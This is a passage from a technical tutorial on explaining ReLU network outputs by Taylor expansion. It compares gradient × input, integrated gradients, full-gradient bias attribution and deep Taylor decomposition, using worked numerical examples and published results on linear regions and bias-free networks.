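From the origin to (2, 1), the gradient (3, 1) gives credits of 6 and 1. They sum to 7, and the remainder is −0.5 · 4 = −2. The two remainders have the same size only because the kink is halfway along the line. On the line from the root (0, 1) to (2, 1), by contrast, x₂ doesn't change, h₂ is active from the start, and h₁ switches on at t = 0.25.

| Root | Gradient taken | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ | Remainder |
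|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | just off the root | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | at the input | 6 | 1 | −2 |
| (0, 1) | just off the root | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | at the input | 6 | 0 | −1 |

With one hidden layer, the remainder is easier to compute because the sum inside each unit changes at a constant rate along the line. If a unit switches on at tₖ, its sum reaches (1 − tₖ) times its total change by the end. The unit's contribution to the remainder is therefore its output at the input times its weight in the final sum, which is 2 for h₂ in the first row of the table and 3 for h₁ in the third. For a unit that switches off, the contribution is the size of its negative sum at the input times the same weight. If the gradient is taken at the input, each contribution is minus the size of the unit's sum at the root times that weight.

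Comparing which units are active at the two ends is then enough to detect any kinks between them. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that, in this kind of network, the number of units active at one input but not the other equals the number of unit boundaries crossed by the line between the inputs. In a deeper network, a unit can switch on, off and on again along one line, so comparing the ends can miss kinks.

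In the running example, both hidden units have positive weights in the final sum, so each kink makes the slope along the line steeper. Credits computed with the gradient just off the root therefore never add up to more than the output, and those computed with the gradient at the input never add up to less. In a network with weights of both signs, the effects of the kinks on the output can cancel. The function max(0, x) + max(0, x − 2) − 2·max(0, x − 3) has slopes of 1, 2 and 0 on the way from 0 to 4. Its output at 4 is 4, and the slope just off the root also gives a credit of 4, although the line crosses two kinks. A zero remainder for one input therefore does not prove that the root and the input are in the same linear region.

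Each term in the kink formula is also a sum over inputs, unlike the product that remained in the smooth example x₁x₂ − 1. We can therefore divide the remainder among the inputs too, as integrated gradients does.

### Roots on flat ground

When an output can never be negative, its roots often fill an area instead of a surface. This happens when a final ReLU clips a score at zero, and in the running example network, whose output is a sum of two ReLUs. Inside such an area the output is constant, so the gradient and every credit are zero, and the remainder equals the full output. For example, neither unit is active at the root (−1, 0). On the way from there to (2, 1), h₁ switches on at t = 0.4 and h₂ at t = 0.6, and their contributions of 3 and 2 make up the full output of 5.

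A root on the edge of the flat area can still be useful if the gradient is taken from the side facing the input. For a clipped score, this means expanding the unclipped score. But a search that stops at the first point with zero output may end just beyond the edge, where the gradient is zero.

The flat area can also make the origin unsuitable, even when the output is zero there. For deep Taylor decomposition, Montavon and colleagues proposed restricting the biases to zero or less, which guarantees a root at the origin. When all inputs are zero, the sum inside each first-layer unit equals its bias, so the unit outputs zero, and the same happens in every later layer.

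Sixt and Landgraf give a simple counterexample to the idea that this makes the origin a valid root for the expansion. In their one-layer network, every bias is −1. Every unit therefore has a sum of −1 at the origin, so the output there is zero and the origin is inside a region where the gradient is also zero. Any input with a positive output has a non-zero gradient, so it must belong to another region. When the output is the plain sum of the units, for example, the gradient g at such an input is the sum of the active units' weights, and g · x equals the output plus the number of active units. Since that is positive, g can't be zero.

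The biases in the running network are 0 and −2, so they meet the restriction. The origin is on the edge of the flat area only because h₁ has no bias, and even then the credits from the origin sum to 3, while the output is 5. If the bias of h₁ were −1, the output at (2, 1) would be 4 and the credits from the origin would both be zero.

### Searching inside the input's own region

The condition for exactness suggests looking for a root only in the region that contains the input. The search then becomes

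minimise ‖ξ − x‖² over ξ, subject to g · ξ + c = 0 and one linear inequality for each hidden unit.

All the constraints are linear, so the permitted points form a convex set, and the squared distance is a convex function. Minimizing it is therefore a quadratic program whose only local minimum is the global one. A standard solver will either find the nearest root in the region or show that there is none, which is not guaranteed when searching the whole input space. Limits on pixel values are also linear inequalities, so they can be added to the constraints.

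The drawback is that there may be no solution. In the region where both units of the running network are active, the output is the sum of two non-negative numbers. It is zero only if both are zero, which happens only at (0.4, 0.8). The input (2, 1) therefore has exactly one root in the closure of its region, and the only credits this method can assign are 4.8 and 0.2. The kinks cause this restriction, since a linear function allows any division of the output, as the previous section showed.

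Adding a third unit, h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), removes the root at (0.4, 0.8) and raises the output at (2, 1) from 5 to 7. The new unit outputs 0.2 at (0.4, 0.8), which is the only point where the pre-activations of h₁ and h₂ are both zero. In the region where all three units are active, the output never falls below 0.2. The origin is still a root of the enlarged network, but it is in the closure of a different region.

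When the units have positive weights in the final sum, a root in the region must set every active unit to zero at once. This gives one equation per active unit, so a solution is unlikely if there are more active units than inputs. With one hidden layer, no constant added to the output, and no more units than inputs, a solution always exists if the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, because some input sets the sums inside the active units to zero and leaves the others unchanged. That input may not resemble the data, and its pixel values may fall outside the permitted range. The argument does not hold for deeper networks, because later units depend on the input only through earlier ones and have their own biases. Units with negative weights make roots easier to find, since their contributions can offset the positive ones.

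Inside the region the output changes by at most ‖g‖ per unit of distance, so such a search must move at least f(x)/‖g‖ from the input to reach a root there. At (2, 1) this minimum is 5/√10, or about 1.58, and the actual root is 1.61 away.

### How many regions there are

The number of regions can be very large. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues note in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) that N hidden units allow at most 2ᴺ activity patterns. With n₀ inputs and one hidden layer of n₁ units, the maximum number of regions is the sum of the binomial coefficients "n₁ choose j" for j from 0 to n₀. The running network reaches its maximum of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions.

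Their main result is that the maximum number of linear regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. They explain this growth as folding. Two ReLUs can compute the absolute value |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is the same for x and −x. Any kink that the next layer creates at a positive value of |x| therefore appears twice in the original input, once on each side of zero. Each further fold can double the number of copies.

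Such networks need carefully chosen weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) discuss Matus Telgarsky's construction, which produces a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 neurons. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases destroyed most of the structure. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) estimates the number of regions for networks of several sizes and also shows a large gap between the maximum and the typical case. With a depth of 4 and a width of 128, the average estimate was about 7,060, against a theoretical upper bound of 4.4 × 10¹⁵.

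Sixt and Landgraf suggest that tiny regions are the more general problem behind the difficulties of expanding a whole network, and they cite the exponential worst case for the number of regions. That worst case is weak evidence about networks in use. The remainder depends on how many kinks lie between the root and the input, where they lie, and how much the gradient jumps at each, rather than on the total number of regions.

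Measurements along lines are therefore more informative. Hanin and Rolnick proved that, for random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of neurons, whatever the depth. In their paper on activation patterns, they trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They counted the regions on lines through the origin and a digit, the lines that an expansion from an all-zero root follows. The average stayed close to 96, the number of neurons, throughout training. It rose only slightly when they randomised some of the labels and the network had to memorise them. These counts cover the whole infinite line, but if even a quarter of the kinks fell between the origin and the digit, the expansion would have to cross about two dozen.

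Counting all the regions of a network is much harder. Stargalla and colleagues proved that it is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no efficient algorithm exists unless a widely held conjecture is false. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard. Neither result prevents the search described above, because running the network once on the input shows which units are active, and that determines the region's inequalities.

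### How large they are

In their paper on linear regions, Hanin and Rolnick give an exact formula for the distance from an input to the nearest edge of its region. For each unit, the formula divides the absolute value of the sum inside it by the length of that sum's gradient, and the smallest result is the distance. At (2, 1) this gives 3/√5 ≈ 1.34 for h₁ and 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 for h₂, so the nearest edge is about 0.89 away.

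During training on MNIST, the average distance to the nearest boundary between linear regions stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N for networks with N neurons. This average was taken over 10,000 random points with the same mean and variance as the data, and actual digits gave similar results. For 192 neurons, the range is 0.002 to 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, changing a single pixel by two steps moves the input about 0.008, the upper end of that range.

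An input near an edge can still share its region with a distant root, because a region can be narrow in one direction and long in another. With 784 pixels and fewer than 200 inequalities, the input can move in many directions without crossing an edge. The measurements do show that an arbitrary root, such as a black or blurred image, is very unlikely to be in the input's region. The distances also varied by several orders of magnitude between inputs, which the average does not show.

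Over the 20 epochs (passes through the data) of training in these experiments, the regions first grew and then shrank. Patel and Montúfar describe later, longer experiments by Humayun and colleagues in which the number of regions near the training data dropped sharply in the last phase of training, and they reproduced similar results themselves. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024), the source of those experiments, reports that regions became much denser close to the decision boundary than away from it. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) treats this migration toward the boundary as established and measures it separately for each class.

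If f is the difference between two classes' logits, its roots are on the decision boundary between those classes, where the kinks gather. Kinks close to the root have a small tₖ, so they count almost fully towards the remainder if the gradient is taken just off the root, and hardly at all if it is taken at the input. For a network trained this long, the gradient at the input should therefore tend to give the smaller remainder, unless the jumps cancel. None of these papers tested that prediction.

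The training objective also affects the number and size of the linear regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) compared four ways of training a network on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. An ordinary classifier divided the plane into the most regions. Self-distillation, in which a network learns from its own outputs instead of labels, produced the largest regions on average.

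Networks can also be trained to have larger linear regions. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) found that normally trained networks had regions too small to give useful guarantees against adversarial examples, and added a penalty that pushes the edges away from the training points. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) had a similar aim, because unstable derivatives make explanations unstable, and extended the approach to residual and recurrent networks. A larger region is more likely to contain an exact root, but enlarging the regions requires retraining, so the credits explain a different network from the one that made the original decision.

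## Networks with and without biases

In a ReLU network with biases, an arbitrary root is very unlikely to share the input's linear region. In a network without biases, the all-zero input is always a suitable root, and computing the credits from it takes a single gradient evaluation.

### Following an input towards zero

A function f is positively homogeneous if f(tx) = t·f(x) for every t ≥ 0, so doubling the input doubles the output. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) proves layer by layer that ReLU networks without biases have this property. Each first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, so multiplying the inputs by t multiplies the sum by t. A bias would break this step, because it does not scale with the inputs. The ReLU preserves the factor, since max(0, tz) = t·max(0, z) for t ≥ 0. The next layer therefore receives t times its original input, and the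 same reasoning applies to every later layer, including the output.

The sum inside each unit at tx is thus t times the sum at x. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a sign, so the same units are active along the whole ray from the origin through x. Setting t = 0 gives f(0) = 0, which makes the origin a root, and no unit switches on or off between it and x. The expansion is therefore exact, with credits

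Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) · xᵢ.

In a bias-free ReLU network, the input credits are gradient × input. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues describe the root as the limit of εx as ε shrinks to zero. The gradient is usually undefined at the origin, where all the network's linear regions meet, but at εx it equals the gradient at x.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, derive the same formula without a root. If x grows by a small fraction ε of itself, the output rises by ε·f(x) because f is homogeneous. The gradient gives this rise as ε times the sum of the products xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, so the products sum to f(x).

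Removing the −2 from the running network leaves

f = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₁ + 2x₂).

At (2, 1) the two units now output 3 and 4, so f = 7. The gradient is still (3, 1), and the credits of 6 and 1 sum to the full output. With ε = 0.01, the reference is (0.02, 0.01), where the output is 0.07. The credits relative to this reference are 5.94 and 0.99, which leaves a remainder of 0.07. The remainder vanishes as ε goes to zero.

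An expansion around a root other than the origin can also be exact. If the output were h₂ − h₁ instead of the sum, it would be 1 at (2, 1), and gradient × input would give credits of −2 and 3. But (3, 1) is also a root of this function, because both units output 5 there, and it lies in the same region as (2, 1). Expanding around it gives credits of 1 and 0, also with no remainder. Homogeneity guarantees that the origin is available as a root, but the analyst still has to choose between it and any other exact roots.

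References taken from data rarely have this advantage. In *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched for pairs of images that activated the same units in a bias-free network and were assigned the same class. They found such pairs easily in networks of 30 neurons, which classified about 30 per cent of images correctly. They found a few in networks with about 80 per cent accuracy and none in networks above 90 per cent. In an accurate bias-free network, an image shares its region with darker and brighter copies of itself, but seldom with another image.

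### Which networks qualify

In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) worked out which layers preserve homogeneity. Fully connected and convolutional layers preserve it if they have no biases. Skip connections, average pooling and leaky ReLUs (which multiply negative sums by a small constant instead of setting them to zero) also preserve it. Max pooling does too, because scaling all the values by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest. The softmax that turns logits into probabilities does not preserve homogeneity, so the credits have to be computed for a logit rather than a probability.

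Batch normalisation, which many image networks use, also breaks homogeneity. It subtracts an average from each unit's values and adds a learned constant, and Geng and colleagues point out that neither of these scales with the input. Deleting the parameters labelled "bias" therefore doesn't make a network homogeneous if such layers remain. For ResNet-50, a deep image classifier with skip connections, Hesse and colleagues used a variant that trains without normalisation.

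They also showed that, for these networks, gradient × input equals integrated gradients with an all-zero reference. For a reference x′, integrated gradients assigns input i the credit

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The integral is the average gradient along the straight line from x′ to x. When x′ is the origin, a bias-free network has the same gradient everywhere on this line, so the average equals the gradient at x.

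The result also covers functions of degree k, for which f(αx) = αᵏf(x) with k at least 1. The gradient at αx is then αᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient at x. The average of αᵏ⁻¹ for α between 0 and 1 is 1/k, so the credit is gradient × input divided by k. For example, the product x₁x₂, a simple form of the multiplication in gated layers, has degree 2. At (4, 2) it equals 8, but gradient × input gives 8 to each input, for a total of 16. Dividing by 2 gives each input a credit of 4, so the credits add up to the output.

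### The cost in accuracy

To measure the effect of biases, Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without them. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The last two columns give the average relative difference between gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Difference in credits, with biases | Difference in credits, without |
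|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences in the last column come from approximating the integral by a finite sum. Credits close to zero can inflate a relative difference, so the figures near 100 per cent may exaggerate how different the heatmaps look. The two methods still clearly disagree when a network has biases.

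Geng and colleagues found similar losses in accuracy. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.37 to 73.82 per cent, and ResNet-18's on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, fell from 67.62 to 67.33 per cent. On two simpler datasets, the difference was less than 0.2 points in either direction. All these networks were trained without biases from the start. Deleting the biases from a trained network changes its outputs; in the running example, the output changed from 5 to 7.

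The losses are surprisingly small given how much a bias-free network cannot compute. At any depth, its output keeps the same sign along every ray from the origin, so it cannot be positive inside a disc around the origin and negative in a ring outside it. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, use the identity max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2 to write a bias-free network with one hidden layer as a linear function plus one that takes the same value at x and −x. The only odd functions such a network can compute, those with f(−x) = −f(x), are therefore linear. Deeper bias-free networks can compute some nonlinear odd functions.

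Geng and colleagues attribute the small losses to the nature of images. Multiplying an image by a positive number changes its contrast but not what it shows, so a photograph of a dog keeps its label. The labels are therefore constant along each ray, as a bias-free network's predictions must be. This explanation would not apply to a task in which the overall size of the inputs matters, such as judging whether a dose is dangerous.

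Hesse and colleagues also tested a task outside vision, predicting from 118 medical attributes whether a person would be alive ten years later. Removing the biases made almost no difference there either. But the attributes were one-hot encoded, so each category had its own input, which was 1 if the category applied and 0 otherwise. The inputs for one question then always sum to 1, so unless the data are centred, a network can recreate a first-layer bias by adding the same amount to the weights of all those inputs. Gradient × input would credit that hidden bias to whichever category applied. Hesse and colleagues recommend checking whether a particular model can do without biases before removing them.

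The practical gain is speed, because gradient × input needs one gradient evaluation per image, while integrated gradients needed about 128 to converge on AlexNet. On the bias-free AlexNet, the two methods scored almost identically in tests that blurred pixels in order of credit. Speed matters most when credits are part of the training objective, for example to discourage a network from relying on the wrong features, because training then recomputes them at every step.

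### What it means to compare with zero

At the origin, every logit of a bias-free network is zero, so the softmax assigns the same probability to every class. Geng and colleagues consider this the right response to an image that contains no information. They found that several well-known classifiers with biases favour particular classes on the all-zero image, the vision transformer ViT most heavily, so zero is not a neutral reference for those networks. The equal probabilities in a bias-free network follow from its architecture and would occur with random weights too, so they are not evidence that the network has learned to treat zero as the absence of an object.

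The ray from the origin to an image consists of the same picture at increasing contrast, and a bias-free network assigns the same class to all of these pictures except the blank one. Moving along the ray toward the origin fades the whole scene, whereas Montavon and colleagues' ideal root for a photograph of a building blurred only the building. Because the trees and sky also fade, they can receive credit wherever their slopes are not zero.

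An input that is zero never receives credit from this root. Consider a unit max(0, x₂ − x₁) that detects a dark pixel next to a bright one. At (x₁, x₂) = (0, 1) its output is 1, and gradient × input assigns all of it to the bright pixel, although brightening the dark pixel would turn the unit off. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2024) describes the same problem for integrated gradients with a black reference, where a dark pixel needs a disproportionately large gradient to get noticeable credit. Hesse and colleagues list this problem among the limitations of their method.

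The meaning of a zero input depends on the encoding. For an image, zero means black if pixel values start at zero, but the average colour if someone has subtracted the mean from the data. In a text network, each word is represented by a list of numbers called an embedding, and an all-zero embedding stands for no word. Sundararajan and colleagues still recommend it, because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

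For a weather model, it is unclear even what an empty input would be. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) suggests several references, including the usual conditions for the time of year and another forecast, depending on the aim of the explanation. It describes having to name one as an advantage, since the reference defines the question the explanation answers. With gradient × input, the need for a reference is easy to overlook because none appears in the formula.

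### Putting the bias back

With the bias of −2 restored, gradient × input still gives 6 and 1 at (2, 1), which sum to 7, but the output is 5 again. The difference of −2 comes from the bias.

In this small network, moving the origin to the root (0.4, 0.8) again removes the bias. Let d be the displacement from the root, so that x₁ = 0.4 + d₁ and x₂ = 0.8 + d₂. The sum inside h₁ becomes 2d₁ − d₂, and the sum inside h₂ becomes d₁ + 2d₂, with no constant in either. At (2, 1) the displacement is (1.6, 0.2), and multiplying it by the gradient component by component gives the exact credits of 4.8 and 0.2 from the previous two sections.

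This works because the boundaries of the two units meet at a single point. With the third unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) from the previous section, no choice of origin would remove all three constants. However, *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Function Spaces* (2026) proves that near any point p, every ReLU network's output equals f(p) plus the output of a homogeneous network applied to the displacement d from p, provided d is small enough. The homogeneous network has the same layer widths, no biases, and hidden units that are either ReLUs or linear. If p is a root, gradient × displacement is therefore exact nearby. It stops being exact only where a displacement reaches a kink that does not pass through p.

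Instead of moving the origin, Srinivas and Fleuret give credit to the biases themselves. They treat each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The network then has no biases in the usual sense, so it is homogeneous in the real and extra inputs together. Applying gradient × input to all of them gives the full-gradient identity,

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ,

where j runs over the biases. At (2, 1), increasing the bias of h₂ by a small amount raises the output by the same amount, so its slope is 1 and its contribution is −2. The identity reads 6 + 1 − 2 = 5. At (1, 0), h₂ is inactive and its bias has a slope of 0, so the identity reads 2 + 0 + 0 = 2.

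Within a linear region, where f(x) = g · x + c, the bias contributions are fixed and add up to c, so the identity splits c into one part per bias. It also explains why gradient × input gives no credit at x = 2 for the network f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) from the first section. The ReLU is inactive there, and the output of 1 comes entirely from the constant outside it.

### How much the biases carry

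In at least some trained networks, the constant is neither small nor the same for every input, so leaving it out of an explanation can matter. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes an experiment in which classifying CIFAR-100 test images from the constant alone gave over 30 per cent accuracy, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. The constant can carry information about the image because it changes from region to region, and the image determines the region.

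Srinivas and Fleuret add that the running averages in batch normalisation, which act as biases, are often much larger than the explicit biases. The full-gradient identity remains exact, but it may then credit much of the output to internal units rather than to pixels, which would only partly show a doctor which part of a scan mattered.

A convolutional layer applies the same bias at every position in the image, so the contributions of that bias form a map. FullGrad combines these maps with gradient × input to make a heatmap. It takes the absolute values of each, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them up. It leaves out the biases of the fully connected layers, which have no position. Because of these steps, the heatmap's values no longer sum exactly to the network's output.

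FullGrad did well in two tests. On ImageNet, blacking out the pixels it ranked lowest changed VGG-16's output less than blacking out those ranked lowest by gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, a method based on a late layer of the network. On CIFAR-100, removing the pixels it ranked highest and retraining the classifier caused the largest fall in accuracy. But when the task was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, a version of FullGrad that kept the signs did better, because the task depends on distinguishing evidence for the 8 from evidence against it. These results support using the heatmaps to rank pixels, but provide little evidence about the identity the heatmaps are based on.

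The individual bias contributions also depend on how the network is written. The expression max(0, x₁ + 10) − 10 equals x₁ whenever x₁ is at least −10, yet its two biases contribute 10 and −10. These sum to zero, but a heatmap of absolute values would count both. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this dependence as a defect. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires identical credits for any two networks that compute the same function. Gradient × input and the sum of the bias contributions within a region satisfy the axiom, but the separate bias contributions do not.

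### Why one number per input is not enough

Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that, in general, no saliency map (any list of one number per input) can satisfy both of two reasonable requirements, weak dependence and completeness. Weak dependence requires the map to be constant within each linear region and to depend only on that region's slopes and constant term. The gradient meets this requirement. Completeness, which they define more broadly than usual, requires a single formula that recovers f(x) from the map and the input for every network. For example, the formula could add up the credits, or multiply each entry by its input and add the products.

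The proof starts from the fact that, with D inputs, a region's affine function has D + 1 numbers (D slopes and one constant), while the map has only D. Under weak dependence, the map is a function of those D + 1 numbers alone, so some pair of different affine functions must produce the same map. At each input in the region, the recovery formula therefore returns the same value for both functions. But two different affine functions cannot agree throughout a region, so the formula is wrong for at least one of them.

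The running network's gradient at (2, 1) is (3, 1) with or without its bias, but the output is 5 with the bias and 7 without it, so no formula that uses only the gradient and the input can give both outputs correctly.

The proof's counting step relies on the unstated assumption that the map varies continuously with the slopes and the constant. Without this assumption, a map could avoid the theorem's conclusion by interleaving the digits of two numbers to store them as one, though nobody could read the result.

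Srinivas and Fleuret extend the proof to maps that use a reference x′, where the formula must recover f(x) − f(x′) from the maps at both points. If x and x′ lie in different regions, the maps lose the difference between the two constants. Srinivas and Fleuret make exceptions for networks without biases, which have no constants, and for points x and x′ in the same region, where the constants cancel. Gradient × input is exact in the first case, and an expansion around a root in the input's region is exact in the second.

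The inputs (1, 1), (2, 1) and (4, 2) all lie in the region where both units of the running network are active, but their outputs are 2, 5 and 12. Credits that must sum directly to the output therefore cannot be constant in that region. At best, each credit is a constant slope multiplied by a changing distance, as in the last column of the table.

| Input | Output | Gradient × input | Bias contribution | Integrated gradients from zero | Credits from the root (0.4, 0.8) |
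|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 and 1 | −2 | 7/3 and −1/3 | 1.8 and 0.2 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 6 and 1 | −2 | 5 and 0 | 4.8 and 0.2 |
| (4, 2) | 12 | 12 and 2 | −2 | 11 and 1 | 10.8 and 1.2 |

Integrated gradients fails even that weaker requirement. Its credit for x₂ goes from negative to zero to positive, although the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 2 at all three inputs and so always rises with x₂ at the same rate. Srinivas and Fleuret call such behaviour counter-intuitive. They illustrate it with a function that has jumps, which no ReLU network can compute, but the table shows that it also occurs in an ordinary network with one bias.

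The second and third inputs differ only in scale, so if they were images, they would be the same picture at two contrasts. Hesse and colleagues compared heatmaps for a photograph of a reflex camera before and after reducing its contrast to 0.3 of the original. The heatmaps differed noticeably for the AlexNet with biases, but were the same up to a constant factor for the bias-free version.

### How averaging absorbs the remainder

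The sign changes in the table come from the part of the path before h₂ switches on. On the straight line from the origin to x, h₂ switches on at the fraction t = 2/(x₁ + 2x₂). The slope with respect to x₂ is −1 before that point and 1 after it. For (1, 1), t is 2/3, so the average slope is −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3. For (4, 2), t is 1/4 and the average slope is 1/2, so multiplying by x₂ = 2 gives a credit of 1. The credit is zero wherever x₁ + 2x₂ = 4, although no unit switches on or off at that line.

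The negative credit at (1, 1) accurately describes the path from zero to that point. Along most of that path, increasing x₂ lowered the output by lowering h₁. The credit is misleading only if a reader takes it to describe how the network responds at (1, 1).

In terms of the kink formula from the previous section, averaging weights each jump in the gradient by the fraction of the path that follows it. For (2, 1), the jump at the halfway point adds 1 to each of the credits 4 and −1 found just off the origin. These additions account for the remainder of 2 and give credits of 5 and 0.

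Compared with gradient × input, averaging along the straight path from zero divides the bias between the inputs. It reduces the credits of 6 and 1 by 1 each, so the two inputs share the −2 equally. At (1, 1), x₁ takes −2/3 and x₂ takes −4/3. In both cases the shares are proportional to the terms x₁ and 2x₂ inside h₂. The same proportionality holds for any unit in a single hidden layer that is inactive at zero and active at the input. This division follows from the choice of a straight path from zero, unlike the equal split in the first section, which was an arbitrary convention. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows more generally that, for sufficiently smooth models, every method satisfying completeness and two other axioms gives a result of the same form, gradient × input plus a remainder.

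A positive bias, by contrast, can make a unit active at zero input, so the unit contributes to f(0). Integrated gradients divides only f(x) − f(0) among the inputs. Adding 1 to the example network's output would therefore leave all the credits unchanged and the extra 1 unassigned.

### Paths and references

Other paths also leave no remainder. By the table in the first section, going from the origin to (2, 1) by changing x₁ first and then x₂ gives credits of 4 and 1, and the opposite order gives 5 and 0. Averaging the two orders, a method from economics due to Shapley and Shubik, gives 4.5 and 0.5.

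Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives two inputs equal credit when swapping them never changes the function and they have equal values at both the reference and the input. Averaging over several paths, as the Shapley–Shubik method does, can also satisfy this requirement. For the function min(x₁, x₂), going from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley–Shubik gives half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

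Averaging also includes gradients from inputs that the network may handle badly. With an all-zero reference, the path runs through very low-contrast copies of the image. Geng and colleagues tested networks with biases on such copies and found that ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75 per cent at full contrast to 67 per cent at a quarter and 47 per cent at a tenth. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 68 per cent at full contrast to 20 per cent at a quarter. For ResNet-18, the classifier therefore mostly fails on at least the first quarter of the path, yet the average gives gradients there the same weight as those near the real image.

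The choice of reference also matters in practice. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet-18, using a heatmap quality score called DiffID (higher is better). Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero image as the reference, 0.272 with an image of the average colour, and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. The score of a method that follows a different path, adding coarse structure before fine detail, varied by only 0.03 across the same three references.

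In particle physics, according to *FRInGe*, averaging credits over references drawn from background events can give more meaningful results than using a zero reference. For each reference x′, the credits sum exactly to f(x) − f(x′), so the averaged credits sum to f(x) minus the average output on the background events. These credits describe what distinguishes an event from typical background, whereas a zero reference compares the event with an empty detector.

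## Expanding one neuron at a time: deep Taylor decomposition

Integrated gradients handles the kinks between a reference and an input by averaging over them. Deep Taylor decomposition instead expands one neuron at a time. A single ReLU neuron has only one kink, so the expansion has no remainder if the root lies on that kink and the slopes come from the active side. A short formula also replaces the search for a root.

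Finding a good root for a whole network is hard. The origin gives an exact expansion for a bias-free network, but Samek, Arras and colleagues note in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that it is usually far from the input, and they blame that distance for spurious negative credits.

Montavon and colleagues describe their 2015 method as divide and conquer. In a network that detects cats, the neurons near the output respond to large features, so the method first identifies which neurons represent the cat, without yet having to choose pixels. By the time it reaches the first layer, it has already assigned the credit to neurons that cover the right part of the picture, and it only has to divide each neuron's credit among a small patch of pixels.

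### The backward recursion

The procedure starts with an ordinary run of the network, which fixes the activation aⱼ (the output) of every neuron j. The output neuron receives a credit equal to f(x). Now suppose that every neuron k in some layer has a credit Rₖ. We treat Rₖ as a function of the activations in the layer below, choose a point ã⁽ᵏ⁾ where that function is zero, and expand around it. Each neuron j in the lower layer collects one first-order term from every neuron it feeds:

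Rⱼ = Σₖ ∂Rₖ/∂aⱼ(ã⁽ᵏ⁾) · (aⱼ − ãⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾).

The same step then divides each credit Rⱼ among the neurons in the layer below, and is repeated layer by layer down to the inputs. If no expansion leaves a remainder, the credits in every layer sum to f(x). In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, in which the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out. The whole calculation takes one forward and one backward pass.

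Because the credit passes through individual neurons, an analyst can also isolate the part that passes through chosen neurons, which a single expansion of the whole network doesn't allow. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, did this for 200 annotated photographs of cats and dogs classified by VGG-16. The animals' heads received about 2.5 times as much credit per pixel as their bodies, and the two parts received it through largely different hidden channels.

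In the running network, the first step divides f = h₁ + h₂ = 5 between the two hidden units. The sum h₁ + h₂ is zero along a whole line, but ReLU outputs are never negative, so (0, 0) is the only root the hidden layer could produce. Both slopes are 1, so each unit's credit equals its activation, which is 3 for h₁ and 2 for h₂. The next step divides each of these credits between x₁ and x₂.

### From a search direction to a rule

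Consider one active neuron with weights wᵢ, bias b and output z = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, look for its root along a straight line through the input. If the line has direction v, its points are x̃ = x − tv for some number t. Moving by t lowers the sum by t · Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ, so it reaches zero at

t = z / Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ.

The slope with respect to input i is wᵢ and the distance from the root is tvᵢ. Multiplying the two gives the credit

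Rᵢ = (vᵢwᵢ / Σᵢ′ vᵢ′wᵢ′) · z,

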